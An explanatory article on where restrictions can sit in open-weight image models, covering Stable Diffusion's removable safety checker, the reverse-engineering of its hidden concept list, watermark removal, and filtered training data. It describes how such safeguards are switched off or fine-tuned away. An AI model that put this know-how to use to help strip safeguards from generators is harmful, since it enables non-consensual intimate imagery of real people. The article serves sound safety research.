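# Safety Checkers and Trained-In Restrictions in Open Image Generation Models

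## What is an open image model, and where can a restriction sit in it?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The picture depends on the model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that are adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Others publish the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model at home, change it and share the changed version. The developer can't monitor this or recall the copies.

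Stable Diffusion is the best-known family of open image models. Researchers at LMU Munich and the firm Runway worked on the first version, which Stability AI released in August 2022. It was small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer. New open models still appear regularly. In November 2026, the company MiniMax released the weights of H3-Image, which generates and edits pictures (TechNode, *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images*, 2026).

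Stability AI shipped the first Stable Diffusion with a separate program, the safety checker, that blacked out images it classified as sexual. People who had downloaded the model could switch the checker off. Developers have since tried to build restrictions into the model itself, and their attempts bear on the broader question of which limits on a generative model still work once its weights are public.

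Most of this work concerns sexual images. Datasets and filters label them NSFW ("not safe for work"), a tag that covers nudity, sex and sometimes violence. The concern is driven by two kinds of abuse. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes synthetic images as well as photographs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the surge in both to a few models whose developers trained them on web data containing pornography and then published the weights with weak safeguards. The main US clearing house for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though that count also includes things like grooming guides. Nearly all of the adult abuse targets women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt,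 2025) labelled about 2,000 downloadable models that imitate identifiable people and found that 96% of them imitated women.

Sexual imagery also suits experiments because software can score pictures for nudity, which lets researchers count how many get past a safeguard. That count is only a proxy for the harm. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for NSFW content in general indicates its use for NCII, since law and ethics limit more direct research. But plenty of nudity is lawful and consensual. NCII also requires the ability to draw a particular person, and a restriction on sexual content gives little information about that ability.

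### From prompt to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoiser and an image autoencoder. A request passes through the text encoder, then the denoiser, then the decoder, which is the second half of the autoencoder.

The text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. Texts and images with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Stable Diffusion uses a series of these lists, one for each piece of the prompt. The first Stable Diffusion took its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for the images and one for the texts (*Learning Transferable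 Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training batch held 32,768 image-text pairs. Training pushed the embeddings of each real pair together and pushed apart those of every other combination of image and text in the batch, of which there were over a billion.

"Close together" here means a high cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

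The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Because images and texts share one space, CLIP can help to judge a finished picture as well as help to make one. A program can embed the picture and a phrase and measure how well they match, with no training examples for that particular phrase. The safety checker uses CLIP in this way.

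The denoiser does the drawing. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which was slow: Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training of the strongest ones at 150 to 1,000 GPU days. Their remedy was to train an autoencoder first, a pair of networks that compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and expand it again, and to do the diffusion on the latent. In training, the software takes the latent of a captioned image, adds random noise, and has the denoiser guess the noise. The weights then shift to reduce the error

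$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where ε is the noise actually added, ε_θ is the denoiser's guess, z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, and τ(y) is the encoded caption.

To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise, the software removes some of it, and this repeats, typically dozens of times, until an image has formed. This loop, called the sampling procedure, is ordinary code outside the weights. It sets the number of steps and how strongly the prompt influences each one. The prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers, where each region of the emerging picture draws on the most relevant pieces of the prompt. People who want to remove a subject from a model often target these layers because they connect the words of the prompt to the image.

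Last, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

More recent models use different components but keep this outline. FLUX.2 (Black Forest Labs, 2025) uses a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model to process the prompt and a transformer to generate the image. Some open image models aren't diffusion models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the one Nvidia released in November 2026 produces a sequence of visual tokens, which a decoder converts into a picture (*英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2*, 2026).

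### Changing a model after release

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a second file as large as the original.

LoRA, which most hobbyists use instead, is much cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

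$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number that the user picks. A 768 × 768 matrix holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 4, B and A together hold 6,144, about one percent as many. Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each adaptation of the language model GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can merge the correction into the model, subtract it again, or share it as a small add-on file.

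Hawkins and colleagues report that training a LoRA to make an image model imitate a chosen person takes as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. They took these figures from model descriptions and online tutorials and did not test them, for ethical reasons, but the method's popularity supports them. LoRAs made up 80% of the roughly 34,000 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

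### Seven places for a restriction

A developer who doesn't want a model to fulfil certain requests can intervene before training, in the encoder, in the denoiser, in the sampling loop or after the decoder. The model's licence and the hosting site's policies also apply, wherever the developer intervenes. These options differ in who operates the safeguard, what users lose by removing it, and how much work removal takes.

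| Place | Who runs the safeguard | What a user loses by removing it | What removal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, before training | Nothing, but there is no part to remove | Images and fine-tuning to teach the missing subject |
| Text encoder | The developer, before release | The ability to read prompts, unless another encoder fits | Little where an unaltered encoder is public; otherwise fine-tuning |
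| Denoiser weights | The developer, before release | The whole image generator, if deleted | Fine-tuning, in an amount that varies widely |
| Sampling procedure | Whoever runs the software | Nothing | A change of software or settings |
| Check on the finished image | Whoever runs the software | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Licence | The developer, through the courts | Permission to use the model | No technical effort; some legal risk |
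| Hosting site | The site's moderators | Easy access | A search for another source |

The third column helps explain how each restriction can be removed. A user can drop a check on the finished image without making the generator any worse, because the check adds nothing to the picture. The same is true of a sampling procedure that steers each step away from unwanted subjects. But the model can't make pictures without its denoiser, so a restriction in the denoiser's weights has to be trained out.

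The deepest place for a restriction is the training data, which developers filter before training the model. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) estimates that retraining Stable Diffusion on cleaned data would take over 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The retrained model might still produce some unwanted output, and developers may not discover that the filtering was poor until a long training run has ended. Concept erasure is attractive mainly because it avoids this retraining. It changes a trained model's weights so that the model stops producing a chosen subject or style.

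Some erasure methods alter the text encoder instead of the denoiser. Developers train the encoder on pairs of unsafe and safe prompts until it represents each unsafe prompt much like its safe counterpart. Kim and Qi see an advantage in being able to use the altered encoder in other models that rely on CLIP. But users can also remove the restriction by swapping the original encoder back in, since OpenAI published the CLIP weights and they remain available.

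Checks on prompts and images are much stronger when a company runs them on its own servers. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some NSFW images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people. Closed weights let the operator refuse requests, but don't ensure that it will. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI, used its image editor to make NCII, and at the peak it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

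Licence restrictions are common but weak. Nvidia limits its new image model to non-commercial research and evaluation, according to 凤凰网, and the first Stable Diffusion also came with usage terms. Kamachee and colleagues call such terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model, because the developer can't see who is breaking them.

Hosting sites have more power in practice, because most people get models and LoRAs from a handful of them. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment processors, it banned models that recreate real people. Users then archived more than 5,000 of those models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, another large repository. Some stayed up there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. A ban makes a model harder to find but doesn't remove the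 copies people already have.

### Absent and suppressed abilities

Two models may both return a clothed figure when the prompt asks for a nude. One never learned to draw nudes because its training data contained too few. The other learned how, but was later trained not to use that ability. Someone who only types prompts may be unable to tell the two models apart.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how fine-tuning affects a model's existing abilities. They found that it rarely changes the underlying ability and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over it. A few further training steps on a task that needs the ability bring it back. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can even remove a safety wrapper by accident. The experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't settle how image models behave, but they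 give a reason to expect that suppressing an ability in those models will be shallow.

With closed weights, the user can change only the prompt, so the wrapper needs to withstand clever wording. With open weights, the user can also train the model further, so the important property is tamper resistance, which is how much data, computing and skill it takes to undo the restriction. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack defences added after training, mostly in language models, even the best fail within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed hazardous biology from the training text of language models and found substantial resistance to tampering for up to 10,000 steps.

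That result may not carry over to image models. In language models, the effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole field of science, but Casper and colleagues find that they do not last when the target is a simpler tendency such as toxicity. Filtering out nudity could plausibly resemble either case. Step counts also overstate how hard a restriction is to remove, since thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training images may be harder to obtain than computing time, but images of adult nudity are not scarce.

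Telling an absent ability from a suppressed one therefore requires fine-tuning the model and measuring how quickly the behaviour appears. Developers seldom report such a test, and Kamachee and colleagues found none in the documentation of ten popular open video generators. Casper and colleagues did a similar review of image and video models commonly used for deepfakes. They found safety data filtering mentioned only in the reports on FLUX and Wan2.x (Alibaba's video generator), in three sentences or fewer, and found no mention of training for tamper resistance in any report. Some developers may do more than they document, but a person downloading one of these models usually can't tell from its documentation which kind of restriction it has, if any.

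## How did Stable Diffusion's safety checker work, and why could users remove it?

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two stages. On 10 August 2022, it offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. By then, more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day with the model, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The first stage reached just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The researchers' version lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from drawing public figures and highly offensive scenes.

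Twelve days later, on 22 August, the company released the weights to the public. A copy had already leaked, the French news site ActuIA reported. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that the one crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found from the code's history that the developers had added the safety checker three days before the public release, so researchers ran the model without one for most of the first stage. Patrick Esser of Runway, who led the project with Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, merged the checker into the official code. His change, recorded as *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*, affects only the script that runs the model and saves the pictures.

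Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* presented the checker as a convenience. The software included it by default to remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user", and people could readily adjust its settings. Under the licence, users were responsible for using the model ethically and lawfully.

### How the checker scored a picture

The checker examined only the finished picture, not the prompt. It ran the picture through the image half of the same version of CLIP whose text half encodes Stable Diffusion's prompts, which produced an embedding of 768 numbers. It then computed the cosine similarity between that embedding and each of 17 fixed embeddings that came with the software. Each of the 17 was the CLIP embedding of a word or short phrase, such as "nude", and had its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity passed its threshold, the software replaced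 the picture with a black rectangle and suggested another prompt or another random starting point.

These thresholds are lower than the 0.96 score of the toy embeddings in the previous section because a picture and a fitting caption usually score only around 0.2 to 0.3 in CLIP. A difference of a few hundredths can therefore separate a match from a mismatch.

The checker also held three "special care" embeddings, all of which stood for depictions of children. If a picture came close to one of these, the checker lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01. Write v for the picture's embedding, c_i for the embedding of concept i and t_i for its threshold. The checker computed

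$$s_i=\cos(v,c_i)-t_i+\delta,\qquad i=1,\dots,17$$

and blacked out the picture if any score s_i, rounded to three decimals, was above zero. The adjustment δ was normally 0. With k_j for the three special-care embeddings and u_j for their thresholds, it became 0.01 whenever

$$\cos(v,k_j)>u_j\quad\text{for at least one } j\in\{1,2,3\}$$

Adding 0.01 to every score has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix reverses the condition for this adjustment. The actual code, which the engineer Boykis reprints in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, adds the 0.01 when the picture is close to a special-care concept. A special-care match never blocked a picture by itself, because the picture still had to score above one of the 17 lowered thresholds.

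In this example with invented numbers, a picture has a similarity of 0.207 to a special-care concept whose threshold is 0.200. The table shows its similarities to three of the main concepts, and its similarities to the other 14 are too low to matter.

| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Score with δ = 0 | Score with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.180 | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| B | 0.184 | 0.190 | −0.006 | +0.004 |
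| C | 0.195 | 0.210 | −0.015 | −0.005 |

The picture exceeds the special-care threshold by 0.007, so the checker sets δ to 0.01, which raises concept B's score to +0.004. One positive concept score is enough to block a picture, so the user gets a black rectangle instead. Without this adjustment, every concept score would be negative and the picture would pass.

Changing the starting value of δ also adjusted the filter's overall strictness. According to a comment in the code, raising it makes the filter stronger but blocks more harmless pictures. The developers chose the phrases and set the thresholds by hand instead of training the checker on examples of pictures to block, and they used CLIP to compare each picture with the phrases. Boykis, who had worked in content moderation, pointed out that moderators' lists of forbidden terms can get extremely long and that 17 entries were only a start.

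### The hidden list

The checker's code was public, but the developers published the concepts only as embeddings, not as words. Rando and colleagues compared this to how websites store passwords. A site keeps a scrambled version of each password, and a thief who steals the file can scramble every word in a dictionary and look for matches. CLIP's embeddings are easier to reverse than a proper password file because similar phrases have similar embeddings, so a close guess helps narrow the search.

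The researchers ran a long list of English words through CLIP, which took about a minute on one graphics card. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. For the other two, they found phrases with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. After publishing, they learned that LAION, the organisation that compiled Stable Diffusion's training images, had a plain-text list of the concepts in an obscure repository. The list confirmed their matches.

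All 17 concepts were sexual, so the checker did not block violence or gore. It did not block violent scenes with children either, because the special-care stage only lowered the thresholds for sexual concepts. The checker also had no concept for identity, so it did not restrict pictures of real people and could stop a non-consensual intimate image only by detecting the nudity.

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the list of concepts. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed text for the model's documentation saying that hiding the concepts would make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. A user commenting on the proposal asked for at least broad hints about what the checker detected besides nudity, since some people would want to be sure that certain things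 never appeared and others would want to know if the checker was hiding too much.

Rando and colleagues accepted that sparing users explicit words was a valid aim, but thought the drawbacks of a secret list outweighed it. Developers who built products on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell what the checker missed, so they couldn't judge whether they needed a stronger filter of their own. A secret list could also be used for censorship. The researchers cited an old computer security principle that a system shouldn't depend on the secrecy of its parts, and asked for open documentation, a public record of known failures and a contact for reporting new ones.

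Their argument is stronger, particularly for a model with open weights. Anyone determined to make sexual images could simply remove the checker, so only people who meant to leave it on needed the list.

### Missed images and false alarms

Because the checker reduced each picture to a single embedding of the whole, some explicit content got through.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to the phrase "nsfw". Fifteen attempts at one prompt can't establish a general error rate, but the contrast with the other prompts suggests that the checker inherited CLIP's odd associations and treated some people differently for no good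 reason.

Other users ran into similar errors. The checker flagged some abstract images, and Boykis got a black rectangle while making a picture of dolphins for a blog post. A programmer who had asked for a toy flying a plane posted *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker* on a course forum. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used two other classifiers to count inappropriate images, citing the checker's "high false positive rate".

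The volunteers who maintain InvokeAI, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, were less critical of the safety checker than Rando and colleagues. In *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, they report that it occasionally flags innocent pictures, frequently misses violent ones and rarely misses sexual ones. The two accounts are compatible, because the volunteers describe ordinary use, in which few people try to get past the checker, whereas the researchers were looking for failures. Neither gives a miss rate over a large sample of ordinary prompts, so how often the checker missed sexual images in practice remains uncertain.

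### Why removal was easy

The safety checker ran only after the image model had finished. In the code that Esser merged, the script decodes the picture, passes it to the checker, and saves what the checker returns. The finished picture is therefore in the memory of the user's own computer before the check begins.

The checker was also a separate download. The research group behind the model uploaded the checker's weights in a 1.22-gigabyte file on the day of the public release, according to the history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022). Deleting that file would have left the image model's weights unchanged.

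A tutorial from the same day shows how little the generator depended on the checker. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022) first explains why readers may sometimes get a black image. Later, to show how the model works, it has them build an image generator from the model's components. This generator has no safety checker and produces images just as well. Hugging Face hosted the weights and maintained the software library that contained the checker, but its explanation of how a diffusion model works didn't need to mention the checker.

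Hugging Face soon added an official setting for running its library without the checker. A member of the fast.ai machine-learning course announced the setting in *Lesson 9 official topic* and asked classmates to use it only for experiments and research. They also warned that turning the checker off in a public service might breach the licence. Someone working at home could ignore the warning with little risk.

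Users also had reasons to remove the checker that were unrelated to sexual images. According to InvokeAI, it needed 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 gigabytes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 used, about a third more. It wouldn't run on cards with less than 6 gigabytes, and it limited the size of the pictures that other cards could make. It also added around a second to each image. The forum user with the toy plane switched the checker off after the false alarm. False alarms give people running the model at home a reason to remove the filter entirely, which users of a company's website can't do.

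A more accurate checker would have reduced that motive but been just as easy to remove. *DiffGuard* (2024) examines the limits of the built-in filters on open models and presents a text-based filter that performs better. The new filter helps people who want protection, but anyone who wants sexual images can remove it as easily as the old one. Rando and colleagues concluded that safety is easier to design into a model than to add afterwards, and thought that cleaning the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter.

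### The same check on a company's server

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, so users couldn't skip its filters, though they might find wording that got past them. The filters checked both prompts and uploaded images, and software and staff monitored for misuse, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*.

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that users had created over 3 million images after about a month. OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and deactivated the accounts. That is fewer than 1,500 flagged images and at most about 450 confirmed violations. The low rate doesn't prove that the filters worked well, because OpenAI had chosen its first users because it trusted them, and the figures leave out any violations that the system failed to flag.

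An operator that runs the check itself can notice when somebody keeps trying to get past it and close the account. It can also replace a weak filter for every user at once, whereas an improvement to Stable Diffusion's safety checker reaches only the people who install it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a combination of prompt classifiers, blocklists and refusals by ChatGPT.

Rando and colleagues also criticised OpenAI for not disclosing exactly which concepts its filter blocked. But hiding the details gave OpenAI some protection. Outsiders had to probe the filter through the website, one request at a time, where the company could monitor them. Stable Diffusion's users had the checker on their own machines and could test it as often as they wanted.

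A company that hosts an open model can get much of this control. Replicate, which runs models for its customers, switches on a safety checker for everyone who uses SDXL (a later version of Stable Diffusion) or Flux through its website, according to its *Safety checking*. Developers who use the same models through its programming interface can turn the checker off, for instance to use their own filter. Replicate can't enforce the check on people who download the weights and run them on their own computers.

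### What a removable checker is still good for

The safety checker could not stop someone who wanted to make sexual images and had a suitable computer. But Stability AI had promised only to remove images that the user might not want, and many users did not want sexual ones. Rando and colleagues noted that Stable Diffusion's community already ranged from children to professional artists. InvokeAI's maintainers warn that Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes produces sexual images unprompted because its training data included such images. Someone who asks for a portrait and doesn't want a nude has no reason to get around the checker, so easy removal does no harm in that case, and even an imperfect filter blocks some unwanted images.

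It also helps honest deployers. A school or small company that puts an image generator on its website may not have the staff to build a filter, and InvokeAI cautions that offering unfiltered images to the public could break the law in some countries. Because the package includes the checker, the deployer gets a basic filter without having to build one. When the software runs on the deployer's own server, visitors can't remove the checker, much like DALL-E 2's users, although the deployer can.

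Having the checker on by default also matters because many people never change the settings they are given. Anyone who turns it off in a public service knows that they are offering unfiltered images and can't later plead ignorance. This is a weak restraint and depends on people caring about the licence, the law or their reputation, but most organisations care about at least one of these.

Even for these purposes, the first checker was mediocre. Rando and colleagues considered it unsuitable for applications with high safety standards. It missed violence, which many schools would also want to block. In InvokeAI's web interface, users who chose to watch a picture being generated could briefly see a coarse version before the checker covered the final one. InvokeAI's maintainers prefer to call it an "NSFW checker" because "safety checker" overstates what it does. InvokeAI blurs flagged pictures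 rather than blacking them out, and lets users switch the checker on or off in the settings.

There is therefore a fairly strong case for shipping such a checker, as long as nobody relies on it to prevent deliberate abuse. People who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) want the pictures that the checker removes. The people depicted are harmed, but have no say in whether the checker stays on.

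### The watermark in the same code

Stable Diffusion's original code included another removable safeguard, an invisible watermark made of tiny changes to a picture that people can't see but software can read. The watermark is meant to let others recognise the picture later as machine-made, and it doesn't block any images. In a copy of the project's instructions on the software index Ecosyste.ms, one command installs both the watermarking package and the library that contains the safety checker.

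The watermark had the same weakness, because the script added it after the model had finished the picture. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Stable Signature* that a user could remove it by changing a single line of code. The watermark was also fragile: in their tests, software correctly recovered 86% of its bits from untouched pictures, but only 52% from pictures cropped to a tenth of their size, close to the 50% that guessing would get. InvokeAI leaves watermarking off by default and encourages people who publish their pictures to turn it on.

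Fernandez and colleagues, most of them at Meta, moved the watermark into the weights of the decoder. They first trained an extractor, a network that reads a hidden 48-bit message from a picture even after someone has cropped or compressed it. Then they chose one message and fine-tuned the decoder until the extractor could read that message in the pictures it produced. The fine-tuning minimised

$$L=L_m+\lambda L_i$$

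where L_m measures how badly the extracted bits match the chosen message, L_i measures visible differences from the original decoder's picture, and λ sets the balance between the two. It took fewer than 500 images and one minute on a single graphics card.

To decide whether a picture came from the model, the extractor reads 48 bits and software counts how many match. An unrelated picture should match each bit with a probability of one half. If the test requires at least 41 matches, the chance of a false alarm is

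$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{k=41}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

or about three in ten million. With an even stricter limit of one false alarm per billion pictures, the researchers could still detect 99% of unaltered images, 84% of those cropped to a tenth, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. They used a model of their own that resembles Stable Diffusion.

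A user can't just skip this watermark, because the decoder that adds it also produces the image. The user would have to change the decoder or find another one. The method came too late for the first Stable Diffusion, whose unmarked decoder was already public. In a new model, the watermark would have to withstand fine-tuning. Fernandez and colleagues tried to train it away and found that image quality deteriorated. But a year later, in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed it from Stable Diffusion 2.1 by fine-tuning the decoder, and image quality held up.

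Removing a watermark built into the weights therefore takes a short training run instead of a one-line code edit. That will deter casual users, who may not even know the watermark is there, but not someone with a strong motive and modest technical skill.

The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) treats Stable Signature as the most representative example of this approach. *AngelFingerprint* (2026) hides a watermark in Stable Diffusion 3 by changing only the values of its weights. The marked model therefore has the same structure as an ordinary fine-tuned one and contains no separate part for a user to find and delete.

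Developers of open language models face the same problem, because users can skip any watermarking step that runs outside the weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) trains the watermark into the model itself and measures how quickly further fine-tuning weakens it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its detector caught 70% of watermarked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier method.

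## What changed when Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on filtered images?

Rando and colleagues thought that filtering the training data would prevent more misuse than checking generated images. OpenAI had already filtered the training data for DALL-E 2, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how it built the filter and what went wrong.

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It built classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content, starting with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the current classifier had flagged. To reduce misses, staff trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different portions of the labelled pictures, noted which violent or sexual pictures these versions tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones.

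OpenAI set its filter thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant removing many good ones. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model something later by fine-tuning, but that it is "much harder to make the model forget". The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The copy trained on filtered data produced less explicit and violent content, as intended, but it also drew fewer women. When asked for a picture of "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew mostly men and the filtered copy drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the web showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased. Word counts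 from the captions were consistent with this, as filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

OpenAI's correction was to make some of the remaining images count for more in training. It trained another small classifier to look at an image x and guess whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, drawing equally from both. The weight of each image was then

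$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image that the classifier assigns to the unfiltered set with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. OpenAI gives the example of a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs fall from half of the dataset to a third and cats rise to two thirds, so giving each remaining dog a weight of 1.5 and each remaining cat a weight of 0.75 restores the original balance.

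With the weights applied, the 14% drop in "woman" shrank to 1%, and "man" became 1% more frequent than before filtering. But weighting can only increase the influence of the pictures that remain. If a filter removes most pictures of people in swimwear, the model still learns from less variety.

For DALL-E 3 in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. OpenAI could filter out less of the training data because it also checked prompts and finished images on its own servers. The developer of an open model cannot rely on such checks.

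### How Stability AI filtered its data

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022, three months after the first version. It trained the new model from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web, after removing images that a detector scored as likely to be sexual.

LAION built the detector, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B*. They gathered about 682,000 training images in five categories: neutral pictures, drawings, pornography, hentai (sexual drawings in the Japanese style) and "sexy" pictures. The first two categories counted as safe and the other three as NSFW. The final version was a small network that took an image's CLIP embedding as input and returned a score between 0 and 1. It flagged about 3% of LAION-5B.

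LAION attached these scores to the images but left most of the images in, so that users could decide what to drop. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that the tags were imperfect and couldn't produce a truly safe subset for a finished product. They recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company dropped every image with a detector score above 0.1, which it calls a conservative setting. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) notes that the suggested threshold was 0.5. *DataComp* (2023), a later dataset project, used a modified version of the same detector and also chose 0.1, to miss as little as possible.

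### What a threshold of 0.1 discards

Suppose that the detector's score p really is the probability that an image is unsafe. Of the images that score exactly 0.1, nine in ten are then harmless. Let c_U be the cost of keeping an unsafe image and c_H the cost of losing a harmless one. Dropping the image makes sense when the expected cost of keeping it is higher:

$$p\,c_U>(1-p)\,c_H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c_H}{c_H+c_U}$$

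A threshold of 0.5 implies that keeping one unsafe image is as bad as losing one harmless image, while a threshold of 0.1 implies that it is as bad as losing nine. These ratios are only a rough guide, because detectors' scores are often poor estimates of probability.

The number of harmless images lost also depends on how many there are to begin with. The table uses a million images, 30,000 of them unsafe (3%, the share that LAION flagged), and invented error rates.

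| Threshold | Unsafe images dropped | Unsafe images kept | Harmless images dropped | Harmless share of everything dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 970 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 28,500 | 1,500 | 19,400 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 29,700 | 300 | 77,600 | 72% |

In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes another 1,200 unsafe images and another 58,200 harmless ones. Harmless images are so much more common that removing 8% of them means losing far more images than the detector was meant to find.

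The real losses at Stability AI's threshold of 0.1 are uncertain. An early version of LAION's detector wrongly discarded 7.96% of the harmless images in a hand-checked test set. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.2 to LAION-Pop, a small selection from LAION-5B, and kept over 90% of the images. So a threshold twice as lenient as Stability AI's may still discard up to a tenth of a collection, although LAION-Pop may contain a different mix of images.

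These losses are uneven across subjects. A detector of sexual images is unlikely to flag a cathedral, but it can easily flag a woman on a beach, a wrestler or a baby in a bath. LAION's detector also classed merely "sexy" pictures as NSFW. If people appear in 30% of the harmless images in the table, and nearly all the false alarms are pictures of people, a threshold of 0.1 removes over a quarter of the harmless pictures of people. The removed pictures disproportionately show skin, limbs and unusual poses, and a model needs such pictures to learn how body parts fit together.

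Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company also said that images of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved.

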